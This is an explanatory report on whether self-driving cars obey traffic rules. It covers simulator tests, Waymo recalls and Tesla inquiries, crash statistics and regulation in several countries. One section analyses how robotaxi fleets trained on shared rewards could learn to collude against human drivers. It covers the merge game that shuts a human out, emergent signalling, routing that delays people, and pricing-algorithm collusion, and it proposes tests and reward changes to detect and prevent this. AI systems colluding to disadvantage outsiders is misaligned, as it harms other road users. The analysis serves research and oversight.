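In the last column, a planner passes a scene only if it obeys the sign and reaches the destination, so the figures are not rates of obedience. CaRL reached the destination in 73.7% of scenes but passed only 2.9%, so it broke the sign's rule on about 96% of the drives it completed. The retrained planner failed more than a quarter of the scenes, but it broke a sign's rule in only 3.4% of them. In another 24.7%, it obeyed the sign but never arrived. With one of the signs for mandatory directions, it complied every time but passed only 36% of the scenes, because it often crashed or left the road. Over a third of its violations came at crosswalks and roundabouts, where it had to yield to others and complied about 81% of the time.

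CaRL also had the highest conventional driving score of the eight planners without access to the signs, although it passed the fewest scenes. Among these eight and the retrained planner, those that collided less tended to obey more signs. This is rough evidence, since there were only nine planners and five were versions of one formula. The pattern did not hold for signs about routes, presumably because a car can turn into a prohibited street without hitting anyone.

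These percentages can't be applied to public roads. Each scene contains a temptation, which makes it harder than ordinary traffic, but the simulator gives the planner the correct sign, which makes it easier. Each scene also tests only one rule. The 200 scenes for each type are ten variations on each of 20 maps, so they may not be independent. For a type with no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% if all 200 scenes were independent. It could be as high as 14% if the ten variations of a map always had the same outcome, because there would then be only 20 independent tests.

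LawBreaker, an earlier tool that Sun, Poskitt and colleagues presented in 2022, looks for violations but doesn't try to measure how common they are. Like REDriver, it works with Apollo and Chinese traffic laws. After each simulated drive, it changes the scene, for example by moving another vehicle, and favors changes that bring Apollo closer to breaking a law. This is a good way to find faults that random driving would miss, but the share of scenes in which Apollo breaks the law depends on how well the search works, so it isn't a violation rate either.

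### Twenty-four closed lanes

The most detailed records from real roads come from recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filled in by Waymo, lists 13 cases of Waymo cars driving into freeway construction zones. On 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp, and on 19 April five more did. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that separated their lane from a closed one. Waymo says it also considered "other events", so there may have been more than 13.

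Passenger Elliot Slade described a drive like this in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He was travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when his robotaxi entered a construction zone with police chasing it. He remembered construction signs and lights, and said the car sped up.

Waymo attributes the defect to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A car with the second fault might detect the cones but swerve between them to get away from a fast vehicle. Waymo says the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp closures, so those six cases look like failures of perception. It doesn't rule out either cause for the Bay Area cases. Waymo doesn't say whether training produced either fault, so there is no good reason to count these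 cases as learned violations.

The remedy addressed both causes. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software that was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down if it might be in one. The company also changed how it identifies planned roadworks and made more remote assistance available.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo filed a second recall, 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Rivers also describes a car that tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police cars drive slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. The car briefly went onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. California had by then barred Waymo's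 driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 20 November it was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo's published explanation of the autumn incidents is much vaguer and mentions only "unusual circumstances". A car could pass the roadblock for several reasons. It may fail to recognise the roadblock, which has no cones or signs, and treat the police cars as slow traffic. A car that recognises the roadblock may still rank making progress above staying behind it. It may also have learned from recordings that people usually overtake slow vehicles.

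Waymo's cars entered closed lanes or ramps eleven times after the June update, so the update did not solve the problem. Whether it helped is unclear, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving twice in the spring, which gave the cars fewer chances to enter a closed lane in some weeks than in others. A fair comparison would require knowing how many closed lanes and ramps the cars encountered before and after the update.

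The dates make the comparison harder still, because all 13 spring cases happened on three days. If seven cars drove into the same roadworks on 18 May because they had the same software, this is closer to one failed test than to seven. When several cars make the same mistake because they share software, which is called a *correlated failure*, it is misleading to treat every entry as independent evidence.

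### The officer behind the traffic

Waymo's other November recall, 26E087, follows a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where officers were directing traffic. According to the car-news site AutoSpies's summary of Waymo's description, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

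The car followed the officer's signal correctly at first. The explanation for its later mistake depends on how the software represented the instruction. The rule could be "stay stopped while an officer is signalling you to stop" or "stay stopped until an officer waves you on". With the first version, the instruction seems to end as soon as a truck blocks the view. The second requires the software to remember the signal, and the car could wait forever if the officer leaves. A hand-written planner and a trained policy could both make this mistake, so the description doesn't show whether the car had learned it. The nearest of the five causes is perception, in the broad sense that the car lost track of something it had already detected.

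Waymo probably reported the same collision earlier, under a federal order that requires companies to report crashes of self-driving cars. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report of a crash in Austin in May 2026. The exact date is blacked out, but the circumstances match. The Waymo stopped at an intersection where officers were directing traffic, started moving after the cross traffic cleared, and collided with a car that an officer had directed into the intersection. The reported speed was 8 mph, nobody reported an injury, and both cars needed towing.

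That report does not mention that an officer had signalled the Waymo to stop. If it describes the same crash, someone counting violations from crash reports would have missed this one. The order covers crashes, so a car that fails to obey an officer but hits nothing may not appear in the reports.

AutoSpies reports that Waymo began installing the fix in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. Establishing whether the fix works is especially difficult because cars so rarely meet officers directing traffic. Even if the fleet got through 300 intersections with an officer without a violation, its true violation rate there could still be one in a hundred.

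### Red lights and school zones

The federal inquiry into Tesla concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that a human was supposed to supervise on every drive. When NHTSA opened the inquiry, PE25012, in October 2025, it had 58 reports of traffic violations with FSD engaged, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. According to Captive International's *Red light for Tesla as US regulators start autonomous vehicle investigation*, most reports described a car entering an intersection on red or changing into a lane for oncoming traffic. TribLive reports that in six cases, a Tesla ran a red light and hit other vehicles in the intersection.

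The inquiry covers about 2.9 million cars, or one report for every 50,000 cars. This figure is nearly meaningless as a violation rate because it doesn't account for how often drivers used FSD or how many red lights they met while using it. Forty-four of the 58 reports were complaints sent to NHTSA, and most drivers whose car rolls over a line on red probably don't send one. The software may also fail without the car breaking the law, if the supervising driver brakes in time. NHTSA seems to have allowed for this, since it asked Tesla about "attempted violations" as well as completed ones.

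Some of the early reports came from a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla told regulators it had taken action there, according to EVMagz. A cluster like this suggests that the software misread something about the place, such as the position of the lights, more than it suggests a general habit of running red lights. But a trained policy can learn a habit that appears only at certain kinds of junction. NHTSA received more reports after October. If those came from elsewhere, a repair at one intersection could not have prevented them.

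None of these reports establishes why the software broke the rules. There could be several causes, and each case also raises the question of why the driver didn't stop the car. NHTSA is separately investigating how FSD drives in poor visibility. It opened that inquiry in 2024 and has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. Neither step means that the agency has found a defect.

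NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition, received on 23 September 2026, claiming that Tesla's robotaxis drive faster than the posted limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three video links. The robotaxis have an automated driving system (ADS), so there is no driver to share the responsibility. NHTSA counted four reports and no crashes among an estimated 1,000 vehicles. It opened DP26010 on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition, so the violations are still allegations.

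If the allegations are correct, any of the five causes could explain them. The map might lack the hours when the lower limit applies, or the camera might miss a flashing sign. The software might prioritize keeping up with traffic over obeying the limit. It might also have learned from drivers who speed past schools, or been penalized too little for speeding in training. Or Tesla might have chosen to tolerate speeds above the limit. Engineers could narrow down the cause by checking which speed limit the car had stored at the time. If the stored limit was wrong, the cause was probably the map or perception. If it was right, they would have to look at the planner.

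In all of these cases, the public record contains a number of violations but not the number of occasions.

| Record | What was counted | What a rate would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls 26E035 and 26E086 | 24 entries into closed freeway lanes or ramps | Closed lanes and ramps the cars met |
| Recall 26E087 | One crash | Officers' stop signals, including those the car obeyed |
| Inquiry PE25012 | 58 reports at opening | Red lights and oncoming lanes met with FSD engaged |
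| Petition DP26010 | Four reports | Trips through active school zones |

Waymo could probably supply most of the missing numbers from its recordings, but it would have to find the closed lanes and signals that its software missed. Searching the software's records for "construction zone" would leave out the zones the software failed to recognise.

### Fewer crashes, repeated violations

Crashes are easier to count than violations, because they leave damage and companies have to report them. Matthew Raifman and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a public dashboard from such reports. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) uses it to show that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. Waymo was also driving much more, and its crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles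 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of this fall may come from Waymo's expansion onto freeways in 2025, since cars generally crash less often per mile there than on city streets.

Most of the crashes were minor. About 80% of those in the county in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and in 82 of 186 the Waymo was stopped. Human drivers often don't report such small collisions, so the total can't be compared directly with police figures. Comparing only serious crashes avoids much of this problem.

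Waymo has made that comparison itself. It reported no crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 67 million miles in Los Angeles, and estimated that human drivers would have had 11 over the same distance. If that estimate is right, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of avoiding such a crash. By the same approximation used for zero violations, zero crashes is compatible with up to about three expected crashes, so the true rate could be as high as 27% of the human rate. This is strong evidence of fewer serious crashes, provided that the estimate for human drivers suits the same roads and conditions.

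Raifman, who doesn't work for Waymo, also thinks self-driving cars are probably quite a lot safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only where companies are allowed to operate them today. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco limits the claim further, to the best of the technology, and says nobody can yet make it for the whole industry. Sceptics add that companies have a reason to underreport or misclassify incidents.

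None of this contradicts the closed lanes. A violation adds to the crash rate only as much as it leads to crashes, and most violations don't. For each rule, the number of crashes per million miles that come from breaking it is

$$\text{crashes} = e \times v \times h$$

where $e$ is how many times the rule applies per million miles, $v$ is the share of those occasions on which the car breaks it, and $h$ is the chance that a violation ends in a crash.

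Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles, and a driverless fleet avoids 90% of them because its software doesn't get drunk, tired or distracted. Suppose also that both meet 10 closed lanes per million miles, and that people enter 1 in 1,000 of them by mistake while the driverless cars enter 1 in 20. If 1 in 100 entries ends in a crash, the closed lanes add $10 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.005$ crashes per million miles to the fleet's 0.4. The fleet still has about 90% fewer crashes than people, although it enters closed lanes 50 times as often. Its crash rate would hardly change if Waymo stopped the cars from entering closed lanes, or if they entered them twice as often.

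The violation can still be dangerous, because the people at risk in a construction zone are often workers on foot, and one crash could be much worse than the fender benders that make up most of the total. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 autumn incidents. By the same calculation as for 300 encounters, collisions could still occur in up to 24% of such entries, and the limit would be higher if the three entries on 9 November happened in the same place for the same reason. So neither the low overall crash rate nor these 11 incidents can settle whether it is safe for the cars to keep driving past roadworks.

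A car can also break very few rules and still crash. One that brakes at every crosswalk may cause collisions behind it, and the retrained planner in the sign tests often obeyed the sign and then crashed. A company therefore has to measure both rule violations and collisions.

### How often do people break the same rules?

Comparable figures for human drivers are scarce, so it is hard to tell whether they break the rules less often. Most cars don't record whether their driver followed the rules, and drivers rarely report their own violations. Police statistics count only the drivers police caught, so they depend on where officers were and what they were looking for. School-bus drivers can count the cars that pass illegally but seldom count the ones that stop, and the number of lawful stops is also missing for Waymo. An estimate of the human rate would be useful only if people and driverless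 cars encountered similar buses on similar roads and their violations were counted in the same way.

Recordings of traffic avoid some of these problems. In the study by Maierhofer and colleagues, 37% of German motorway vehicles failed the safe-distance test, but a vehicle failed if it was too close for even a single time step. A company that instead published the share of time its cars kept a safe distance would get a far better number without driving any better. The Torc researchers made a fairer comparison by running the same check on their planner and on the human drivers.

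Robotaxi companies could do something similar on real roads, because their cars constantly record the human drivers around them. When a Waymo car waited for the school bus in Austin in January 2026, four other vehicles drove past the bus. If the company counted every vehicle that met a stopped bus near one of its cars, and how many of them stopped, it could calculate how often human drivers stop on the same streets, at the same times of day and for the same signals. The figure would be somewhat biased, because people may copy a robotaxi that stops, or lose patience and go round it. An outside researcher would also have to check the recordings, because the company would be judging both its own cars and the drivers it wants to outperform.

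## Could self-driving cars coordinate to get around the rules?

Cars *coordinate* only if what one car does depends on what another does. The seven Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes on 18 May 2026 need not have coordinated, because they share software and could all have failed in the same way.

Engineers often want cars to coordinate. In *platooning*, vehicles drive in a close convoy and exchange radio messages so that they can all brake at almost the same moment. *Unlocking Mutual Gains* describes a similar design for merging, in which connected cars form a coalition to limit losses in safety, comfort and traffic flow. Each car's share of the losses was smaller in one big coalition than when it acted alone. This doesn't rule out harm to drivers outside the coalition.

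Cars that train together can also develop a *convention*, a shared way of driving that nobody programmed. The simulated cars in Tartu often gave way to other cars when they were on the main road. A convention like this may conflict with traffic law, but the cars don't necessarily gain anything from the conflict.

A more serious possibility is that a group of cars could gain by getting around a rule together in a way that one car could not alone. Several conditions normally have to hold for cars to learn this. Their rewards must be shared, or at least aligned, so that a car doesn't lose by doing its part. They need a signal, which can be a message or just visible motion such as slowing down. They must also meet repeatedly during training, and the other cars must be learning too. A car that trains only among recorded vehicles can't discover a joint manoeuvre, because recorded vehicles never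 respond to what it does.

Cars with frozen software can't work out such an arrangement on the road, so it would have to be in the software before release.

### Two robotaxis and a merging driver

Suppose two robotaxis from the same fleet are driving one behind the other. The lane beside them is about to end, and a human driver in that lane is level with the gap between them. The law requires cars to merge alternately, so the rear robotaxi has to let the human in.

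The rear robotaxi can let the human driver in or try to close the gap to the front robotaxi. If it tries alone, the human gets in anyway and the rear robotaxi has to brake hard. But if the front robotaxi slows down at the same moment, the gap disappears and the human is stuck at the end of the lane. The table shows how many points each driver would get for a quick and smooth trip.

| Front robotaxi | Rear robotaxi | Front's points | Rear's points | Fleet total | Human's points |
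|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | Lets the human in | 10 | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| Drives on | Closes up | 10 | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| Slows down | Lets the human in | 9 | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| Slows down | Closes up | 9 | 9 | 18 | 3 |

If training rewards each car only for its own points, the front car drives on, because it loses a point by slowing down whatever the rear car does. The rear car then gets 6 points for letting the human in and 4 for closing up, so it obeys the law. If training rewards both cars for the fleet total, they score highest by shutting the human out. The front car loses one point by slowing down, but the rear car gains three, which raises the total from 16 to 18.

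The fleet total doesn't include the human's loss. Across all three drivers, the lawful merge is worth 24 points and shutting the human out is worth 21.

Separate rewards don't always prevent this. Suppose the same two cars keep meeting at such merges and each is in front half the time. They average 8 points per merge if they obey the law and 9 if they always shut the human out. A front car that refuses to slow down gains one point now, but if the other car then stops cooperating for good, it loses an average of one point at every later merge. If $\delta$ is the probability that there will be another merge after each one, slowing down pays when

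$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 1, \quad\text{that is, when } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The left side is the expected number of later merges. Two particular cars in a fleet of thousands will rarely meet that often on the road, but they may in a small simulation. Each car would also have to detect when its partner had stopped cooperating, and respond.

### Road rules that nobody programmed

Simulated cars can develop conventions from very simple rewards. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained a single policy to drive all the cars and maximise their total reward. The reward contained no traffic rules. A car gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for hitting something or leaving the road. It also received small penalties for jerky driving and for being far from its destination.

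The cars learned to stop at traffic lights, keep to lanes, keep their distance and slow down near pedestrians. At one intersection, the car that arrived first also left first about 85% of the time. The cars obeyed the lights more often when there was more traffic or when their sensors were less reliable. A car that was alone at the intersection had no reason to stop, and one with good sensors could sometimes cross safely on red.

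These conventions were partly arbitrary. The cars received the state of the light as a number, with no indication of which number meant "stop". The researchers had to watch each finished policy to see which number it treated as red. On a simulated highway, faster cars moved to the right and slower cars to the left, the reverse of the usual practice where people drive on the right.

In most of the experiments, the cars could signal only through their visible motion. In one, each car could also send a single bit, a 0 or a 1, to the car behind it. The bit had no predefined meaning, but it became linked to the sender's direction, more strongly when the sensors were less reliable. So cars can develop their own signals when these are useful.

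Pal and colleagues report that the cars kept a safe distance 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for human drivers in recorded traffic. Their test for a safe distance is much weaker than the German motorway rule because it considers only the difference in speed between two cars, so two cars at the same speed would need no gap.

The experiment meets all the conditions for joint rule-breaking, since the cars had a common goal, met repeatedly, could signal and learned together. They developed something like traffic law instead, probably because orderly driving got them all to their destinations fastest. There were no human drivers on the road for them to take advantage of.

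Sisask and colleagues included pedestrians in their simulation, but the pedestrians followed fixed paths and never reacted to a car. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped only 39% of the time. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car usually passed behind them, but it cut in front 15% of the time. The cars had learned to accommodate road users that could respond to them, but they yielded to pedestrians far less reliably.

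They also relied too much on such partners. In CARLA, where other software controls the traffic, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake while another vehicle was coming towards it. Both vehicles stopped in time, but neither made way, so they stayed stuck. *TerraZero* (2026) describes the general problem as policy drift, in which cars that keep adapting to each other can move away from normal driving.

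### Fleets that take the faster route

Route choice is the best-studied way a fleet can gain at other drivers' expense. It breaks no traffic law, but it shows how small individual decisions can add up to a disadvantage for everyone outside the fleet.

Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, simulated 1,000 drivers who choose between two routes every day. Route A takes 5 minutes when empty but fills up quickly, and route B takes 15 minutes but has more room. With $q_A$ and $q_B$ vehicles on the two routes, the travel times in minutes are

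$$t_A = 5\left(1+\Big(\frac{q_A}{500}\Big)^2\right), \qquad t_B = 15\left(1+\Big(\frac{q_B}{800}\Big)^2\right)$$

Suppose 650 people take route A and 350 take route B, some of them out of habit or taste. A then takes 13.5 minutes and B takes 17.9, for an average of 15.0. Now a fleet replaces 100 of these drivers, 65 from A and 35 from B, and sends all of its cars along A. A now takes 14.4 minutes and B takes 17.3. The fleet's cars therefore average 14.4 minutes, about 0.6 less than the original average, while the remaining human drivers average 15.4, about 0.4 more.

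In the full simulation, people also adjust their routes from day to day, and the fleet's operator predicts their choices perfectly. A small fleet that minimised its own total travel time still gained at human drivers' expense. But when the fleet made up more than about 25% of the traffic, it moved some of its own cars to the slower route to relieve the faster one, and human drivers benefited even more than the fleet. A fleet-wide reward can therefore lead a large fleet to choose routes that also help human drivers, because most of the congestion it causes delays its own cars.

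The harm doesn't require a shared reward either. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör and replaced 377 of them with cars that learned their routes by reinforcement learning. The cars couldn't send each other messages, but each received information about the routes earlier cars had taken. The researchers repeated the experiment with different rewards.

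| What the reward favours | Self-driving cars' travel time | Human drivers' travel time |
|---|---|---|
| The car's own speed | −4.57% | +0.70% |
| Its own speed and the fleet's | −4.28% | +0.71% |
| Its own speed and human delay | −4.59% | +0.75% |
| Human delay only | +36.29% | +5.43% |
| Everyone's speed | +23.06% | −0.27% |

Cars trained with the selfish reward delayed human drivers by practically the same amount as cars trained with the partly shared one. Each result is an average of only three runs, so the tiny differences between the first three rows mean little. In the last row, cars trained to reduce everyone's travel time failed to learn the task and slowed traffic overall.

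The cars that were rewarded only for delaying people are more relevant to traffic rules. Some of them chose the longest route between two points. The researchers suggest they did so because that route has priority at a busy intersection, so a stream of cars on it holds up everyone who has to give way. A check that tests one car at a time would find nothing wrong, because each car uses its right of way lawfully even though together they use the priority rule to delay other drivers. But the reward was extreme, and the cars made their own trips 36% longer, so a company would be unlikely to choose this for ordinary business reasons.

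A fleet's operator might also profit from making ordinary driving worse. When Jamróz and colleagues let drivers switch between driving themselves and joining the fleet, the strategies that slowed human drivers tended to win the fleet the largest share of traffic. This result depends on a simple model of how people switch.

Joint learning is also difficult. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, found that cars learning routes together often failed to reach the best solution, even in trivial cases such as sharing two roads, or needed very long training. This makes the cars less likely to discover by chance a complicated scheme for getting around the rules.

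### A lesson from pricing, with limits

Algorithms can learn to cooperate against outsiders even when each has its own reward and they exchange no messages. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which pricing algorithms competed in a simulated market. Each learned by trial and error which prices earned it the most, and they consistently ended up charging more than they would have under normal competition.

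The algorithms kept prices high by punishing price cuts. If one algorithm undercut the others, they lowered their prices for a while and then gradually raised them again. The cut therefore earned less than it first seemed to, just as a robotaxi that refuses to slow down could lose points at later merges. The researchers found similar results when they varied the number of sellers and added uncertainty.

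But such an arrangement is harder to learn on the road than in this market. Cars in traffic mostly encounter unfamiliar cars for a few seconds, whereas the same few sellers meet in every round. A car's motion is also more ambiguous than an exact price, since a car may slow down for a pothole. A seller can punish a rival by lowering a price, but a car that punishes another by blocking it risks a crash, which most reward formulas penalise. A frozen driving policy can only carry out punishments it learned before release.

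The experiment shows that separate rewards and a ban on messages are not enough to rule out coordination, but it doesn't show how likely cars are to coordinate.

### Has this happened on public roads?

None of the federal accounts of Waymo's violations involving school buses, closed lanes and police officers, or of the red-light reports about Tesla, describes cars coordinating to get around a rule. The known causes are software faults, weak perception, badly ordered priorities and a remote worker's mistake.

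The evidence from simulation is also limited. Cars have developed conventions together, and fleets have gained while leaving human drivers worse off, but the cars in these experiments never learned to break a traffic law together. The Tartu cars learned to drive round the red-light line, but each car could do that alone.

The incident files might not reveal coordination, because they usually describe what one car did. If one robotaxi slowed down and the one behind it closed the gap in front of a merging driver, the report would probably describe impatient driving by the second robotaxi. An investigator would have no reason to ask why the first had slowed down.

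### Taking the partners away

The most direct way to test for coordination is to change which other cars are on the road. In the closed-lane case, engineers could send a single simulated car through a copy of the same roadworks, with no other Waymo cars nearby. If it enters the closed lane about as often as it did in a group, each car was making the mistake on its own.

In the merging game, the front car gives up its own time, so engineers could test for coordination by watching when it slows down. They could run the same merge many times, first with a fleet car behind it and then with a model of a human driver. If the front car slows down mainly when a fleet car is behind it, that is strong evidence of coordination. If it slows down equally often in both cases, it may only be cautious near merges. The human model has to drive much as the fleet car did until the front car slows down, because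 otherwise the front car may be reacting to a different speed or distance.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, although they were looking for poor generalisation, not rule-breaking. They placed several planners in 1,000 difficult scenes and changed the software controlling the surrounding traffic. Scores range from 0 to 100, and a planner gets 0 for any scene in which it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to arrive.

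| Planner | Among self-play cars | Among cars trained on human driving | Among replayed human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 59.5 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| Hand-written, follows its lane | 20.5 | 15.7 | 12.1 |
| Hand-written, compares 15 plans | 29.1 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| Trained on human driving | 33.3 | 36.2 | 37.7 |

The self-play planner's score fell by 35% when replayed drivers replaced its usual partners, and Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it had adapted too closely to those partners. But replayed drivers can't react to the car being tested, which makes the scenes harder for almost any planner. The two hand-written planners, which never had training partners, lost 41% and 29%, so most of the self-play planner's drop may have nothing to do with familiar partners. The planner trained on human driving improved with replayed drivers, which suggests that familiar traffic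 helps. A test for coordination needs comparison planners like these, because a change in behaviour with new partners isn't in itself a sign of coordination.

Engineers can also block messages between the cars. If the front car then stops slowing down for its partner, the cars were probably using the messages to coordinate. If it still slows down, the cars may be using visible motion as a signal, as they did in most of Pal and colleagues' experiments. Engineers could test this by adding small random changes to the front car's speed, or by hiding from the policy which vehicles belong to its own fleet.

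They would need to repeat these tests for each release. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that small changes in reward weights can produce very different group behaviour. A release that passed with one set of weights could fail with another, even if every car still drives well on its own.

### Removing the gain

Coordination is easier to prevent when the cars gain nothing from it. In the merging game, the simplest measure is to use an action mask or a runtime check to stop the rear car from closing up. The fleet then gets 16 points if the front car drives on and 14 if it slows down, so the front car has no reason to slow down. Reliably enforcing the rules on each car therefore prevents any scheme that requires a car to break a rule, but it doesn't help against a stream of cars that only uses its right of way.

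For such cases, the reward has to include the effect on other people. If training adds the human driver's points to the fleet total with a weight $w$, the lawful merge scores $16 + 8w$ and shutting the human out scores $18 + 3w$. The lawful merge scores higher if $w$ is above 0.4. Engineers should avoid rewards based only on the fleet's performance, but giving everyone else a small weight may not be enough.

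Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, tested a reward that penalizes self-driving cars for delaying others. They simulated traffic in Ingolstadt, Germany, where self-driving cars made up 40% of 1,035 vehicles. To measure how much a car delayed others, they removed it, ran the same day again and compared everyone else's travel times. Cars rewarded only for their own speed lengthened human trips by 1.7%. When the delay they caused to others was given a weight of 0.1 in the reward, the increase fell to 1.1%.

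The self-driving cars' own gain rose from 3.74% to 3.79%, but it varied by about 0.7 points between runs. The researchers present the rise as a benefit to the cars, though it is safer to conclude that consideration did little to reduce their gain. At a weight of 0.2, human drivers gained only another 0.1 points, and traffic as a whole did worse than at a weight of 0.1. The method also takes a lot of computation, because measuring every car's effect adds about four million simulations to training. Engineers could instead use the removal test on a sample of finished drives to find cars whose presence delays human drivers but speeds up the rest of the fleet.

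Training can also make the cars drive more like people. *SPACeR* rewards cars trained through self-play for behaving like a model trained on human driving. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that a similar approach made cars less dependent on their training partners. Neither method was designed to prevent cars from breaking rules together. People also sometimes block merging drivers, so the human examples would need to be checked for such behavior.

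On the road, a company should record every message between its cars and the positions and planned paths of any fleet cars nearby. It should also record instructions from a central routing system, since the operator can coordinate cars that never message each other. An investigator could then replay the merge without the front robotaxi and see whether the rear one would still have closed the gap.

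## What must a company show before its cars may drive themselves?

Before letting a company run driverless cars, most governments want some assurance that the cars will obey traffic rules. In some places an authority examines the company's evidence, and in others the company's own declaration is enough.

### An acceptably low risk of breaking the law

Britain has an unusually explicit test. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally" in specified places and circumstances. It drives legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The definition therefore allows some risk, but it doesn't set a numerical limit. After authorising a vehicle, the transport secretary may suspend or withdraw the authorisation over a single infraction.

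The Act requires a separate statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this as the legal benchmark for human driving. It is a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

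The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, contains ten draft principles. The first is that cars should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. The Code mixes legal duties with advice, as Sartor and Wyner pointed out, and the draft doesn't separate them. Ignoring the advice could therefore count against a car's maker even if the car broke no law. The tenth principle covers comparisons with human drivers and data derived from those drivers. These drivers should be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so a company couldn't make its cars look good by comparing them with tailgaters. It is less clear whether the principle also applies to the recordings used for training. If it does, it would exclude recordings of drivers who roll through stop signs.

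No company can get an authorisation yet, because both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement first. In October 2026, the department still had to analyse the responses, and another consultation was due around the turn of the year (techUK, *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*). Robotaxi companies can use a separate permit scheme, for which the government laid regulations before Parliament in April (Department for Transport, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026).

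### One approval, many traffic codes

EU authorities approve a type of automated driving system (ADS) under the 2022 regulation, but each member state has its own traffic rules. The European Commission's draft annexes (2021) therefore required the maker to list the countries and areas where the system "had been assessed to comply with local traffic rules". According to the regulation's recitals, the assessment relies heavily on traffic scenarios, so a rule is tested only if one of the scenarios involves it.

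The regulation originally postponed dealing with cars built in unlimited numbers. An amendment that took effect in March 2026 removed the limit on production numbers for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

Under the rules for driver assistance, full compliance with local traffic law "might not be fully achievable" because the law differs so much between countries, according to a text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. Those rules leave it to the driver to make up for this. The maker of a driverless car can't rely on a driver, so it has to teach the car each country's rules or keep it out of that country.

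In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving. One is a regulation that will bind the countries that apply it, probably including the EU, Japan and South Korea, and they will recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. According to the United Nations notice, it will formally count as adopted and take effect on the same day, unless enough countries object by the end of January 2027.

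The other text, a global technical regulation, is a template for national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the United States, China, the EU and the UK all voted for it. Each still decides whether to adopt any of it.

Under both texts, a car must comply with traffic laws and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). The template sets no numerical performance requirements, as the law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Instead, the company must present a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

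### Germany, China and the United States

Germany has had a law on driverless cars since 2021. A federal authority approves the vehicle, and a second authority approves the area where it will operate. The car must be able to obey traffic rules by itself. If it could continue only by breaking one, it must stop somewhere safe and propose a manoeuvre to a human *technical supervisor*, who decides whether to allow it. This is sensible when the car can pass a parked truck only by crossing a solid line. The car must also refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, even if the supervisor ordered it. That duty would have been useful in Austin in January 2026, provided the car had recognised that driving past the school bus put students at risk.

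China started a national pilot scheme for Level 3 and Level 4 cars in November 2023. A carmaker and an operator apply together, and ministries assess the car before it joins traffic in a limited area. China's representative told the UN forum in June 2026 that China was willing to implement the global technical regulation. Companies would then also have to present a safety case, but the UN vote alone doesn't change Chinese law.

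In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles while states regulate driving. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. Such a standard is easy to write for brakes, by setting a speed and a maximum stopping distance, but much harder to write for "yield when necessary". In May 2026 there was still no federal safety standard for ADSs. NHTSA asked in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) whether the UN template would conflict with existing standards. Sidley's lawyers thought the country would almost certainly not turn the template into regulations.

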